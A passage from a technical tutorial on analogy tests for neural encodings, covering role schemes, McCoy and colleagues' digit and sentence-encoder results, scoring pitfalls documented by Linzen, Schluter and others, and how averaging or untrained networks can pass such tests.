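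If 4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9 holds and the digits' vectors aren't too similar, that is evidence against right-to-left and bidirectional roles, but not against a bag of words. Only a failed equation can count against a bag of words, and the failure helps choose between schemes only if a rival scheme predicts it. A network that fails the equation in the first row, for example, has neither a bag-of-words encoding nor left-to-right, right-to-left or bidirectional roles.

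The equation in the last row is more useful here, because a bag of words is the only one of the six schemes that guarantees it. If position doesn't matter, 4,6,7 - 6,7 and 9,4,8 - 9,8 both leave 4:r0. With left-to-right roles, the 4 is first in one sequence and second in the other. A network that fails this equation isn't just adding up its digits without regard to position. Its encoding might still ignore order, though, because the equation mixes sequences of two and three digits, and the difference in length could cause the failure.

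A simpler test is to reorder a single input, which keeps the length fixed. A bag of words gives 4,6 and 6,4 the same encoding, so h(4,6) - h(6,4) = 0. This is also an analogy, with c = d.

Real encodings never satisfy any of these equations exactly, so the analyst has to compare the sizes of residuals. Comparing equations made of different digits is risky, because some digits may have more similar vectors than others. One remedy is to reorder just one of the four inputs:

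4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9

4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 9,3

These two equations use the same digits and lengths. With left-to-right roles, only the equation ending in 3,9 is guaranteed to hold. Any encoding that ignores order represents 3,9 and 9,3 identically, so it gives both equations the same residual. A consistent difference between the residuals can therefore only come from order.

### The copying network

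McCoy and colleagues' demonstration lets visitors run such tests on the digit-copying network. The visitor enters three sequences, the page uses the network's hidden states for them to predict the encoding of a fourth, and the network's decoder turns that prediction into digits. The analogy succeeds if the decoder produces the right sequence. Buttons generate analogies that fit only left-to-right roles, analogies that fit only right-to-left roles, and "bidirectional" analogies, which fit left-to-right, right-to-left and bidirectional roles.

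McCoy and colleagues report that the bidirectional analogies always succeed, the left-to-right analogies succeed less often, and the right-to-left analogies succeed least often. They conclude that the network uses bidirectional roles in which the count from the left carries more weight. They give no success rates. Their evidence is also indirect, because a network with left-to-right roles, right-to-left roles or a bag of words would also pass every bidirectional analogy. The case for bidirectional roles comes from the failures on the other two kinds of analogy and from the fact that a bag of words couldn't copy digits in order.

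The algebra explains why those failures are partial. Write r(i,j) for the role vector of a digit that is i-th from the left and j-th from the right. Under bidirectional roles, the two sides of 4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9 differ by

(f(4) - f(3)) ⊗ (r(1,3) - r(1,2)) + (f(6) - f(9)) ⊗ (r(2,2) - r(2,1)).

Each bracket of role vectors compares two roles with the same count from the left. If the count from the right makes little difference to the role vectors, both brackets are small, and the decoder may still produce the right digits. For the right-to-left analogy, 4,6,2 - 6,2 = 4,3,9 - 3,9, the difference is

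(f(6) - f(3)) ⊗ (r(2,2) - r(1,2)) + (f(2) - f(9)) ⊗ (r(3,1) - r(2,1)).

Here the roles in each bracket have the same count from the right but different counts from the left. So a network whose role vectors depend mostly on the count from the left will do better on left-to-right analogies, as this one does. The fitted TPRs in the 2018 paper are consistent with this. When McCoy and colleagues used them in place of the encoder, the decoder copied over 99% of sequences correctly with bidirectional roles, 87% with left-to-right roles and 11% with right-to-left roles.

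The demonstration also generates "ambiguous" analogies, for which left-to-right and right-to-left roles predict different answers. For example, what completes

4,6,2 - 6,6 = 4,3,2 - ?

Under left-to-right roles, the 6 in second position cancels and the left side is 4:1st + 2:3rd - 6:1st, so the missing sequence must be 6,3. Under right-to-left roles, the left side is 4:3rd from end + 2:last - 6:last, so the missing sequence must be 3,6.

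The two answers contain the same digits, as they do in every ambiguous analogy. The fine-to-coarse result implies that each completed equation also holds for a bag of words, which determines the digits in the fourth sequence. The decoder therefore has to choose only between two orders, so neither the choice of digits nor the length of the answer can favour one scheme over the other.

Bidirectional roles guarantee neither answer. The predicted encoding differs from the encoding of 6,3 by (f(3) - f(6)) ⊗ (r(2,2) - r(2,1)) and from that of 3,6 by (f(3) - f(6)) ⊗ (r(2,2) - r(1,2)). Since the filler difference is the same in both, the outcome depends on whether the network represents "second of three" more like "second of two" or more like "first of two". An ambiguous analogy can therefore show which direction dominates, but not that the network encodes position in only one direction.

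### Four sentence encoders

McCoy and colleagues also tried role-diagnostic analogies on four models that encode a sentence as a single vector. The models date from 2013 to 2017, before transformers became the standard architecture for language, and are now mainly of historical interest.

- InferSent read each sentence in both directions. Its developers trained it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
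- Skip-thought learned to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the version that reads in one direction only.
- The Stanford sentiment model, SST, combined words along the branches of a grammatical tree to predict how positive a film review was.
- SPINN also worked along a tree, but its developers trained it on natural language inference.

The models' vectors ranged in length from 25 numbers for SST to 4,096 for InferSent.

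McCoy and colleagues used a limited vocabulary to keep the sentences plausible. They rearranged each analogy into four equations, each with a different sentence alone on one side, and measured the distance between the two sides. All four distances are the same measurement, the residual of the original analogy, because moving terms across an equals sign changes at most the sign of the difference between the sides.

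They then divided the distances by the average distance between vectors in the analogy set. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the analogies hold exactly. Each column gives the average score over the analogies that McCoy and colleagues considered diagnostic of that role scheme.

| Model | Bidirectional | Tree position | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
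| InferSent | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Skip-thought | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SST | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| SPINN | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

McCoy and colleagues read the results for InferSent, Skip-thought and SPINN as most consistent with bidirectional roles, and those for SST as most consistent with tree-based or bidirectional roles. They took the poor scores in the bag-of-words column as a sign that the models represent some structure. They also allowed that the models might use an untested role scheme or an encoding that isn't a TPR.

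The evidence for bidirectional roles is weaker than it looks in the table. Every analogy that holds under bidirectional roles also holds under left-to-right roles, right-to-left roles and a bag of words, so low distances in the bidirectional column don't favour any of the four. The case for bidirectional roles therefore depends on the higher distances in the other columns, and some of the gaps are small: 0.29 against 0.34 for InferSent, and 0.25 against 0.27 for SST's left-to-right column. McCoy and colleagues don't report the number of analogies in each column or the spread of their distances, so readers can't judge how much of a 0.02 gap is noise.

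The bidirectional distances are also far from zero. None of those four schemes can account for this error, because all of them guarantee the analogies in that column. SPINN's bidirectional distance is 0.44 and its worst distance is 0.56, so most of its error is present even on these analogies.

The columns also differ in sentence length, as well as in the role scheme they are supposed to test. Apart from trivial cases, the bidirectional column can only contain quadruples of equal-length sentences, while analogies that separate left-to-right from right-to-left roles, such as the "I see now" example, have to mix lengths. McCoy and colleagues don't report the sentence lengths or how many words the sentences share.

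This could produce the same pattern in a model that ignores word order completely. Imagine an encoder that averages the vectors of the words in a sentence. Among sentences of equal length, the average is the sum divided by a fixed number, so every bidirectional analogy holds exactly. In the "I see now" analogy, the encoder divides by three for the longer sentences and by two for the shorter ones, and the residual is one sixth of the length of

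f(I) + f(see) - f(you) - f(know).

The averaging encoder would score 0 in the bidirectional column and above 0 on analogies like "I see now". It would therefore look bidirectional under McCoy and colleagues' interpretation, although it encodes nothing about position.

Word overlap could have a similar effect. A residual can't be longer than the combined length of the two offsets a - b and c - d, so if the sentences in each pair have very similar encodings, the distance will be small whatever roles the model uses. A column with more word overlap within its pairs could easily have lower scores for that reason alone.

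The results give some reason to distrust the analogies. The four models differ in architecture and training, yet all of them have their lowest distance in the bidirectional column and their highest in the bag-of-words column. SPINN is the hardest to reconcile with the bidirectional reading. It builds its encodings along a tree, and of the TPRs that McCoy and colleagues fitted to it, the one with tree roles matched best. Yet its distance on the tree analogies is 0.49, the same as on the left-to-right ones and higher than on the bidirectional ones. In all four models, the tree and left-to-right columns are within 0.01 of each other. The two columns may share many analogies, since McCoy and colleagues don't say whether an analogy that fits several schemes counts towards several columns.

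The high distances in the bag-of-words column are better evidence, because an exact bag of words would score 0 there. An averaging encoder could also fail some of these analogies if they mix lengths, so the fairest comparison is with the left-to-right and right-to-left columns, where lengths also vary. Skip-thought shows the clearest difference, with a bag-of-words distance of 0.51 compared with 0.34 and 0.37. InferSent's distances are closer, at 0.40 compared with 0.35 and 0.34. For SST and SPINN, the bag-of-words distance is only 0.02 and 0.03 above the right-to-left one. Skip-thought's encodings therefore probably depend on word order, but the evidence is weaker for the other three. Reordering one sentence in each analogy would have settled the question, because both versions would have contained the same words.

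Even for Skip-thought, sensitivity to order doesn't show that the model has roles. None of the TPRs that McCoy and colleagues fitted to its encodings matched them well, whatever the role scheme. The encodings might depend on order in a way that can't be split into one contribution per word.

The analogies also seem to conflict with the fitted TPRs, among which a bag of words did nearly as well as most of the structured schemes. *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2020) summarised the fitted TPRs without mentioning the analogies, and described the four models as showing few signs of structure. But the two methods test different parts of an encoding. Across ordinary sentences, most of the variation in the encodings may come from which words the sentences contain, and a bag of words can capture that. An analogy subtracts the encodings of sentences that share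 words, which removes much of this variation and makes a small effect of order easier to see. The 2018 paper offers much the same explanation, that the models encode structure only weakly and that information about which words are present largely masks it.

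## Scoring an analogy, and how scores mislead

Researchers use four scores to measure how nearly a - b = c - d holds: the length of the residual, the cosine between the two offsets, whether a search for the predicted vector finds d, and whether the network's own decoder turns that vector into d. The same four encodings can score very well on one and very badly on another.

Take four made-up encodings:

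a = (1, 10), b = (1, 9), c = (10, 1), d = (10, 3).

Going from a to b subtracts 1 from the second number, while going from c to d adds 2 to it. The two changes point in opposite directions, so this is a poor analogy. The predicted fourth term, c - a + b, is (10, 0).

### The residual

The most direct score is

R = ‖(a - b) - (c - d)‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. In the example the leftover vector is (0, 1) - (0, -2) = (0, 3), so R is 3. This is also the distance from the predicted term (10, 0) to the real d. Rearranging the equation as a - c = b - d leaves R at 3.

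A residual of 3 means little without a yardstick. McCoy and colleagues divided theirs by the average distance between encodings, which gives a simple chance value. Suppose the four encodings are independent random draws from one distribution, and let V be the sum of the variances of their coordinates. Variances of independent quantities add up whether we add or subtract the quantities themselves, and the means cancel. The expected squared length of a - b is therefore 2V, and that of a - b - c + d is 4V. The second is twice the first, so the typical residual is √2, or about 1.41, times the typical distance. (Strictly, this is a ratio of root-mean-square lengths. For normally distributed encodings the ratio of the average lengths is also √2, and for other long vectors it is usually close.)

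The four sentence encoders in the 2018 paper scored between 0.24 and 0.56, far below 1.41. But word overlap alone can lower the score. If the sentences in each pair were a fifth as far apart as sentences are on average, two unrelated offsets at right angles would give a score of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28.

An encoder can even get a perfect score by discarding the element that the analogy changes. If a network ignores the second digit, then h(2,5,7) = h(2,1,7) and h(3,5,0) = h(3,1,0). Both offsets are zero, and so is the residual. A network that encodes the second digit very faintly will also have a small residual, however irregular its offsets are. The residual therefore needs comparing with the offsets themselves:

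relative residual = R / √((‖a - b‖² + ‖c - d‖²) / 2).

This ratio is 0 for an exact analogy, √2 for offsets at right angles and 2 for offsets that are equal and opposite. For the blind encoder it is 0/0, which is undefined, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong. In the example the ratio is 3/1.58 = 1.90, close to the worst possible value.

The relative residual depends on how we arrange the equation. Dividing the residual by the lengths of a - c and b - d (12.7 and 10.8) gives only 0.25. In a thin parallelogram, dividing by the long sides makes an error look small, so dividing by the short sides is the stricter choice.

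### The cosine between the offsets

The second score is

cos(a - b, c - d) = (a - b) · (c - d) / (‖a - b‖ ‖c - d‖).

The cosine between two offsets is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on length, so an offset ten times too long can still score 1. It also changes when we rearrange the equation. In the example, a - b and c - d have a cosine of -1, but a - c and b - d have a cosine of 0.98.

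For offsets of equal length, the squared relative residual is 2(1 - cosine). A cosine of 0.89, which Zhang and McCoy report for changes of subject in one sentence-embedding model, then corresponds to a relative residual of 0.47. The offsets have a lot in common, but the prediction error is still almost half as long as the change being predicted.

If offsets were spread evenly over all directions in an n-dimensional space, the cosine between two unrelated offsets would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n (about 0.06 for 256 dimensions). But real encodings form clusters, which can raise this average well above 0.

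*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) measured this effect in word2vec vectors, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. For encyclopedic relations, such as country and capital, the average cosine between offsets was 0.20. Re-pairing the words at random, so that France might go with Beijing, only lowered it to 0.17. Countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. Pairing the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another gave 0.26, more than the true pairs. The average fell to zero only when both words were random.

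### Retrieval from a candidate pool

Most work on word analogies uses a search instead. The analyst computes c - a + b, ranks every encoding in a candidate pool by its cosine with that vector, and counts the analogy as correct if d comes first. This is 3CosAdd:

answer = the x that maximises cos(x, c - a + b).

If every vector has length one, it is the same as maximising cos(x, c) - cos(x, a) + cos(x, b), hence the name. Levy and Goldberg introduced 3CosMul in 2014, which multiplies and divides the cosines so that one large term can't dominate the sum. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, give it as

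answer = the x that maximises cos(x, b) cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 guards against division by zero. The formula makes sense only for positive cosines. Two negative cosines multiply to a positive number, so a candidate unlike both b and c could win. Hidden states can have negative cosines, and replacing each cosine with (1 + cosine)/2 avoids the problem.

The standard versions of both methods exclude a, b and c from the pool. We can see the effect by adding a fifth encoding, e = (8, 6), to the example and ranking all five by their cosine with (10, 0).

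| Candidate | Cosine with the predicted term |
|---|---|
| c = (10, 1) | 0.995 |
| d = (10, 3) | 0.958 |
| e = (8, 6) | 0.800 |
| b = (1, 9) | 0.110 |
| a = (1, 10) | 0.100 |

The candidate nearest to the prediction is c. When the three inputs are excluded, d is the nearest and the analogy counts as correct, even though the offset pointed the wrong way. This happens because the offset is so short that the prediction stays next to c, and d is c's nearest neighbour among the remaining candidates. 3CosMul also picks d, by 1.01 to 0.86. The result depends on the candidate pool too. An extra candidate at (10, -2) would have a cosine of 0.981, higher than d's, and the same four encodings would then fail the test.

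### How much of the score comes from the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found the same artefact in real word vectors. He tested three sets of word2vec vectors on the 14 analogy categories published with word2vec. For one set of vectors, when he allowed the input words as answers, the nearest word to c - a + b was c in 93% of cases and b in 5%; when he excluded them, average accuracy was 60%.

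Linzen then ran searches that misuse the offset or leave it out. The nearest neighbour of c, found without using a or b, was right about 24% of the time. The nearest neighbour of b + c, which ignores a, was right about 31% of the time. For plurals, the neighbour of c alone was right 70% of the time. Even c + a - b, which reverses the offset, found the right plural 45% of the time, because "dogs" is so close to "dog" that the direction of the offset hardly matters.

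Of the three sets of vectors, the one with the lowest accuracy (53%) had the largest lead (42 percentage points) over simply answering with the nearest neighbour of c. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the set with the most evidence of regular offsets.

His other check was to run each analogy backwards. "Debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" becomes "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" Both questions describe the same parallelogram, so the residual is identical, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%. Linzen attributes this to several cities sharing a state, so that their offsets to it can't all be equal. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and countries, where each word has one partner. Across categories, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72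 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that excluding the input words from the possible answers can reverse a ranking. She compared GloVe word vectors of different lengths. With the inputs excluded, vectors of length 300 did best, scoring 71.9%, compared with 46.2% for length 50. With the inputs allowed, length 300 scored 19.4% and length 50 scored 30.4%.

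Nissim and colleagues saw a similar drop in another set of vectors, from 74% to 21% for 3CosAdd and from 75% to 47% for 3CosMul. Researchers had cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence of gender bias in word vectors, but Nissim and colleagues pointed out that the exclusion rule kept the software from answering "doctor", which was in the question. When they allowed that answer, 3CosAdd returned it. They argue that this result is not good evidence of bias, without denying that word vectors contain biases.

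The studies disagree on which input usually comes back. Linzen and Schluter found that it was nearly always c, whereas Nissim and colleagues report that it was mostly b. The formula treats b and c alike, so both results show the same failure, in which the prediction hasn't moved far enough from one corner of the parallelogram towards d.

The predicted term lies at distance ‖a - b‖ from c and at distance R from d, so it is closer to d only if the residual is shorter than the offset a - b. When the two offsets have equal lengths, their cosine must exceed 1/2, which means the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. (This condition is for straight-line distance, but cosine ranking gives the same result if c and d have equal lengths.) Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.30 for inflections, such as plurals, and lower averages for the other three groups of relations.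 With cosines this low, the search should usually return c.

Schluter argues that the search returns c because a and b are so close that they cancel out. Fournier and colleagues reply that the offsets have similar lengths, so if the step from c to d is long enough to reach d, the step from a to b should be too. The 60-degree condition supports their reply, because it stays the same when every offset shrinks by the same factor. Fournier and colleagues also found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors. Short offsets do matter once the search excludes c, because they make c's nearest neighbour a more likely answer.

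Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, had already shown that the offset method and two better-performing alternatives depend on how similar the vectors are to each other. Fournier and colleagues make this dependence explicit by expanding the dot product of the prediction with d:

(c - a + b) · d = c · d + (b - a) · (d - c) + (b - a) · c.

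The first term measures how similar c and d are. The second measures whether the offsets agree, which is what the test is for. The third is the same for every candidate. In the example the three terms are 103, -2 and -1, so nearly all of the score comes from the similarity of c and d. The first term was also the largest on average in word2vec, and the second was almost always smaller, though still positive.

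Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured in bits how much nearness to c and the offset each help to find d. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so finding one word among 400,000 takes 18.6 bits. On the word2vec test set, nearness to c supplied about 15 bits, and the offset added 1.8 on average. For relations such as synonyms and antonyms in BATS, using the offset made the search harder by one bit.

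The comparison probably understates the offset's importance, because most of the 15 bits rule out words unrelated to c. In a pool of close alternatives to d, being near c would provide much less information. A bit or so can also make a large difference when few candidates remain. For nationality adjectives, 1.2 bits from the offset raised Montalvão's smoothed measure of accuracy from 30% to 69%.

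### Regularities that the test measures badly

None of this proves that word vectors lack regular offsets. Fournier and colleagues argue that critics often confused flaws in the test with an absence of regularities. To separate the two, they proposed the pairing consistency score, which compares true word pairs with shuffled pairs, in which each first word has the wrong second word. The score is the probability that a randomly drawn cosine between two true offsets exceeds a randomly drawn cosine between two shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

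On word2vec vectors, the score was 0.85 for inflections, 0.68 for derived forms such as words made by adding a suffix, 0.56 for encyclopedic relations, and 0.54 for relations such as synonymy. Word2vec vectors therefore encode grammatical relations as fairly consistent directions, though not consistent enough to meet the 60-degree condition. The evidence is much weaker for facts such as capitals, even though they are famous examples.

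The new score also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors built partly from a knowledge graph, got 36% of inflection analogies right by retrieval, compared with 69% for word2vec, but Numberbatch had the higher pairing consistency, at 0.92.

Shuffling works less well as a control for filler-role analogies. In h(2,5,7) - h(2,1,7) = h(3,5,0) - h(3,1,0), each true offset replaces a single digit. Pairing 2,1,7 with 3,5,0 instead changes all three, so the shuffled offsets will usually be less parallel in any encoding that represents which digits are present, and even a bag of words would pass easily. A better control keeps the digits and changes only their order, as in the earlier pair of equations ending in 3,9 and 9,3.

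### Lengths and origins

Schluter also objected to the practice of rescaling every vector to length one before the test. Rescaling raised accuracy from 65.3% to 71.9% for GloVe vectors of length 300, but for a network's hidden states it can instead break analogies that hold exactly. The earlier encodings of 2,5, 2,1, 3,5 and 3,1 were (7, 2), (5, -1), (8, 3) and (6, 0), which have equal offsets, but after rescaling the relative residual is about 0.3. Any parallelogram formed by four distinct vectors of equal length is a rectangle, so the rescaled analogy can hold exactly only when the two changes are at right angles.

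Cosine retrieval has a related weakness even without rescaling, because it measures angles from the origin. Adding the same vector to every encoding leaves all offsets and residuals unchanged, but it changes the cosines between encodings and can change which candidate ranks first. If the shared vector is long, every cosine is close to 1. Subtracting the average encoding first removes this dependence on an arbitrary origin, and ranking by straight-line distance avoids it.

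### What the pool contains

An analogy search can only return words in its candidate pool, so changing the pool can change the answer. Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", using a formula that looks for the most parallel offset below a set length. The answer was "nurse" with the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000, and "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency, with 100,000. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) note in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that open searches like this one may have several answers that are acceptable to different degrees. Digit sequences avoid this problem because the role scheme determines a single right answer.

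Zhang and McCoy took account of Linzen's criticism and kept the inputs in the pool. This matters a great deal in their digit test because the target d agrees with c in three to five of six positions, while a random sequence of their 20 symbols agrees with c in 0.3 positions on average. If c were excluded, d would usually be its nearest neighbour, so a search that ignored the offset could do very well. With the inputs included, d still ranked first in 99.2% of cases for their networks, so the offsets must be fairly regular.

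Retrieval from this pool does little to test whether an encoding represents order, however. The pool contained only the sequences used in the 1,000 analogies, at most 4,000 of the 64 million possible. An exact bag of words satisfies all of these equations and could confuse d only with another sequence that contains the same symbols. A rough count suggests that the pool would include such a sequence for about 3% of targets, so a bag of words would score about 97% even if every tie counted as a failure. Zhang and McCoy's networks must encode order to copy and reverse sequences, but the retrieval score doesn't show that they do.

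Adding reordered versions of d to the pool fixes this. Zhu and de Melo (2020) did so for some of the tests in *Sentence Analogies*, and also added versions of d with words deleted, masked or negated. With such a pool, averages of GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, solved 1.4% of the entailment analogies, although they did well on simpler analogies with an open pool. Zhu and de Melo attribute most of the failures to the masked sentences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of word order.

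Reordered candidates create ties, and the score can then depend on how ties are handled. A bag of words encodes all six orders of three different digits identically. If the software picks the first of several equal maxima, the bag of words scores 100% when the target is always listed first and 0% when it is always listed last. Rounding can also break ties arbitrarily, because adding the same numbers in a different order may give a slightly different sum. The safest rule is to treat candidates whose scores differ by less than a small tolerance as tied, and to give a credit of 1/m when the target ties with m - 1 others for first place. The bag of words then scores 1/6, the chance rate for six orders.

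### Decoding the predicted term

Feeding c - a + b to the network's own decoder avoids the need for a pool. The score is

decoding accuracy = the share of quadruples for which decode(c - a + b) is the sequence encoded by d.

McCoy and colleagues use this test in their demonstration. It measures whether the network can use the prediction, which geometry alone can't establish. It is also much harder to pass by accident, since a random guess among the 1,000 three-digit sequences is right 0.1% of the time.

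Scoring an analogy by decoding the result can miss large geometric errors. For a simple recurrent network that reverses sequences, Zhang and McCoy's fitted TPR accounted for only 83% of the variance in the encodings, so the typical error was about 41% of an encoding's typical distance from the average. The decoder still produced every test sequence correctly from the fitted encodings. It evidently doesn't rely on the missing part, so an analogy could also decode perfectly despite a sizeable residual. Conversely, a small error in a direction to which the decoder is sensitive may change the output.

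Counting correct digits instead of correct sequences inflates the score. If c and d differ in one of three digits, a decoder given c itself gets two of the three right without any analogy. Teacher forcing, the common practice of supplying the correct previous digit at each decoding step, also gives the decoder help it wouldn't normally have. Many networks, including InferSent, have no decoder.

### A scoring procedure

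The table gives each score in three reference cases. The middle column assumes encodings without clusters, and N is the number of candidates.

| Score | Exact analogy | Unrelated encodings | Encoder blind to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual ÷ mean distance | 0 | √2 | 0 |
| Relative residual | 0 | about √2 | undefined |
| Cosine between offsets | 1 | about 0 | undefined |
| Retrieval | d comes first | 1/N | d ties with c |
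| Decoding | the sequence for d | 1 in the number of possible outputs | a guess at the changed element |

Excluding the inputs hides the warning in the last column, because it breaks the tie in d's favour. No single score covers every case, but most of the problems above have a cheap remedy:

1. Keep the original lengths of the encodings. If any of the scores compares encodings by cosine, subtract the average encoding first.
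2. Check that the offsets aren't close to zero compared with the average distance between encodings. If they are, record that the network barely encodes the change and don't count the analogy as a success.
3. Compute the relative residual, using whichever pair of opposite sides is shorter. A value below 1 is a minimum requirement, since above it the prediction is usually no closer to d than to one of the inputs. Report the spread across quadruples as well as the average.
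4. Repeat the calculation with one input reordered, and compare the two residuals quadruple by quadruple.
5. For retrieval, put a, b and c in the pool, along with the reorderings of d and sequences that differ from d in one element. Split the credit for ties, and retrieve each of the four terms in turn. If a comparison with older work requires excluding the inputs, also report how often the nearest neighbour of c is correct on its own.
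6. If the network has a decoder, let it generate the whole sequence without help, and report accuracy on the changed elements separately. Decode the real encoding of d as well, because a network that can't decode its own encoding of d can't fairly fail on the prediction.

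## Encodings that pass without learned role structure

A network with random weights can pass an analogy test with a residual of exactly zero, and so can a plain average of word vectors. Better scoring wouldn't exclude these cases, because the equation does hold in them. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that training produced the structure or that the structure has anything to do with roles.

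### Averages of token vectors

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each one. Many sentence-embedding models then average these vectors, a step called mean pooling. With v(1), ..., v(n) as the vectors of the n tokens, the encoding is

h = (v(1) + ... + v(n)) / n.

An encoder that averages token vectors would have appeared to use bidirectional roles in McCoy and colleagues' sentence test if each vector depended only on its own token. When the sentences have equal lengths, only a test of word order reveals that the encoder ignores order.

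A test of word order doesn't help if the token vectors also depend on position, as they usually do in transformers. Suppose a network adds each digit to its position number, squares the result and takes the average. The sequence 4,6 becomes ((4 + 1)² + (6 + 2)²)/2 = 44.5, while 6,4 becomes ((6 + 1)² + (4 + 2)²)/2 = 42.5. This encoding distinguishes the two orders, yet it is slot-additive, because each digit's contribution depends only on the digit and its position. It remains slot-additive if we replace squaring with any other function, including a layer of random weights.

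In a mean-pooled transformer, additivity can fail only if tokens influence each other through attention before the average is taken. A successful analogy between sentences of equal length therefore shows only that attention has left the encoding roughly additive.

Unequal lengths do disturb it. Let b have n tokens and let a be b with an extra token whose vector is v. If the other token vectors stay the same, then

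a - b = (v - b) / (n + 1).

Adding the extra token moves the average towards that token, in a direction that depends on the previous average. If c adds the same token to another n-token input d, the residual is ‖b - d‖/(n + 1). For unrelated word vectors, the relative residual is about √(2/(n + 1)), or 0.82 when going from two words to three and 0.43 when going from ten to eleven. An average can therefore look more regular on long sentences just because long sentences have more similar averages.

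Multiplying each encoding by its number of tokens turns the average back into a sum, so the equation holds exactly. The analyst has to do this before any rescaling to length one. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, doesn't guarantee additivity either, and it has no similar correction.

A plain average of word vectors would pass the sentence test used by Zhang and McCoy. Their candidate pool includes the target with its subject and object swapped, and an average gives those two sentences the same encoding. But their ranking counts only candidates with a strictly higher cosine than the target, so a tie counts as a success and the average would score 100%, apart from rounding errors.

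Their linear probes rule out this explanation for at least one embedding model, ModernBERT. The probes identified the subject 99.3% of the time and the object 96.5% of the time. No probe could identify which of the two nouns was the subject from an average of fixed word vectors.

### The token at the reading position

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and each layer adds an update to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream:

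h = e(current token) + the updates from each layer.

Suppose an analyst reads the vector at the last digit and tests

4,6,2 - 4,6,5 = 3,9,2 - 3,9,5.

Both offsets contain e(2) - e(5), whatever the layers do. Suppose this shared part is twice as long as the updates' contribution to each offset, and the two contributions are perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine between the offsets is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the relative residual is √(2/5) ≈ 0.63. The analogy looks fairly good, although all of its regularity comes from the token embedding table.

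Subtracting e(2) and e(5) doesn't fully solve the problem, because some updates may also depend mainly on the current token. Reading the vector at a later token that is the same in all four inputs works better. Zhang and McCoy read their language models' vectors at each sentence's final period. The period's embedding cancels within each offset, so any difference between the encodings must have come from earlier positions through attention. Their recurrent networks also received the same end marker after every sequence.

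Reading at the period removes the current token's contribution, but the pooling problem remains. An attention head outputs a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from the positions it can access. If the weights depend only on position, the output is slot-additive. For two digits x and y with weights 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.7 Vf(x) + 0.3 Vf(y), where V is the head's matrix. This is a linearly transformed TPR in which each role vector is a single number. A newly initialised transformer typically has small weights, so its attention weights are nearly equal and each head's output is close to a plain average.

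### Untrained recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can have role structure from the start without any pooling. A linear recurrent network follows the rule

new state = A · previous state + U · current input,

where A and U are matrices. If the state starts at zero, then after T inputs it is

h = Σ A^(T-t) U x(t),

where the sum runs over t from 1 to T. The last input is multiplied by U alone, the one before it by AU, and the one before that by A²U. Each input's contribution depends only on what it is and how far it is from the end. The encoding is therefore an exact TPR with right-to-left roles.

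In the simplest case, the state is a single number. With A = 10 and U = 1, the state becomes 4, then 46, then 462 as the network reads 4,6,2, so the encodings satisfy 462 - 62 = 439 - 39. With A = 0.1, the encodings of 4,6,2 and 6,2 are 2.64 and 2.6, and those of 4,3,9 and 3,9 are 9.34 and 9.3. Both differences are 0.04.

The same cancellation works for any matrices A and U, including random ones. An untrained linear network therefore satisfies every right-to-left analogy, even when the inputs differ in length, but it generally fails left-to-right analogies with unequal lengths. With A = 0.1, for example, 4,6,2 - 4,6 is -3.76, but 3,9,2 - 3,9 is -6.37.

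Practical recurrent networks aren't linear, but they can be nearly linear before training. LSTMs and gated recurrent units use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old information the network keeps and how much new information it adds. When the weights and inputs are small, every gate is close to 1/2. The update of the LSTM's memory, or of the gated recurrent unit's state, is then approximately

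new state = (½ I + ¼ V) · previous state + ½ U · current input,

where I is the identity matrix and U and V are the random weight matrices that compute the new content. This is the linear network above with A = ½ I + ¼ V.

*No Training Required* (2019) used random LSTMs of this kind as sentence encoders. Their weights came from a uniform distribution between -1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the length of the hidden state, so with 4,096 units no weight exceeds 1/64 in absolute value. The paper also used echo state networks, which have fixed random recurrent weights and gradually lose the influence of older inputs. This usually happens if every eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

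Fading leaves a linear network's analogies exact but makes some of their offsets tiny. If A is half the identity matrix, the sixth digit from the end has 1/32 of the weight of the last digit. A decoder might fail to recover that sixth digit even though the analogy's residual is zero.

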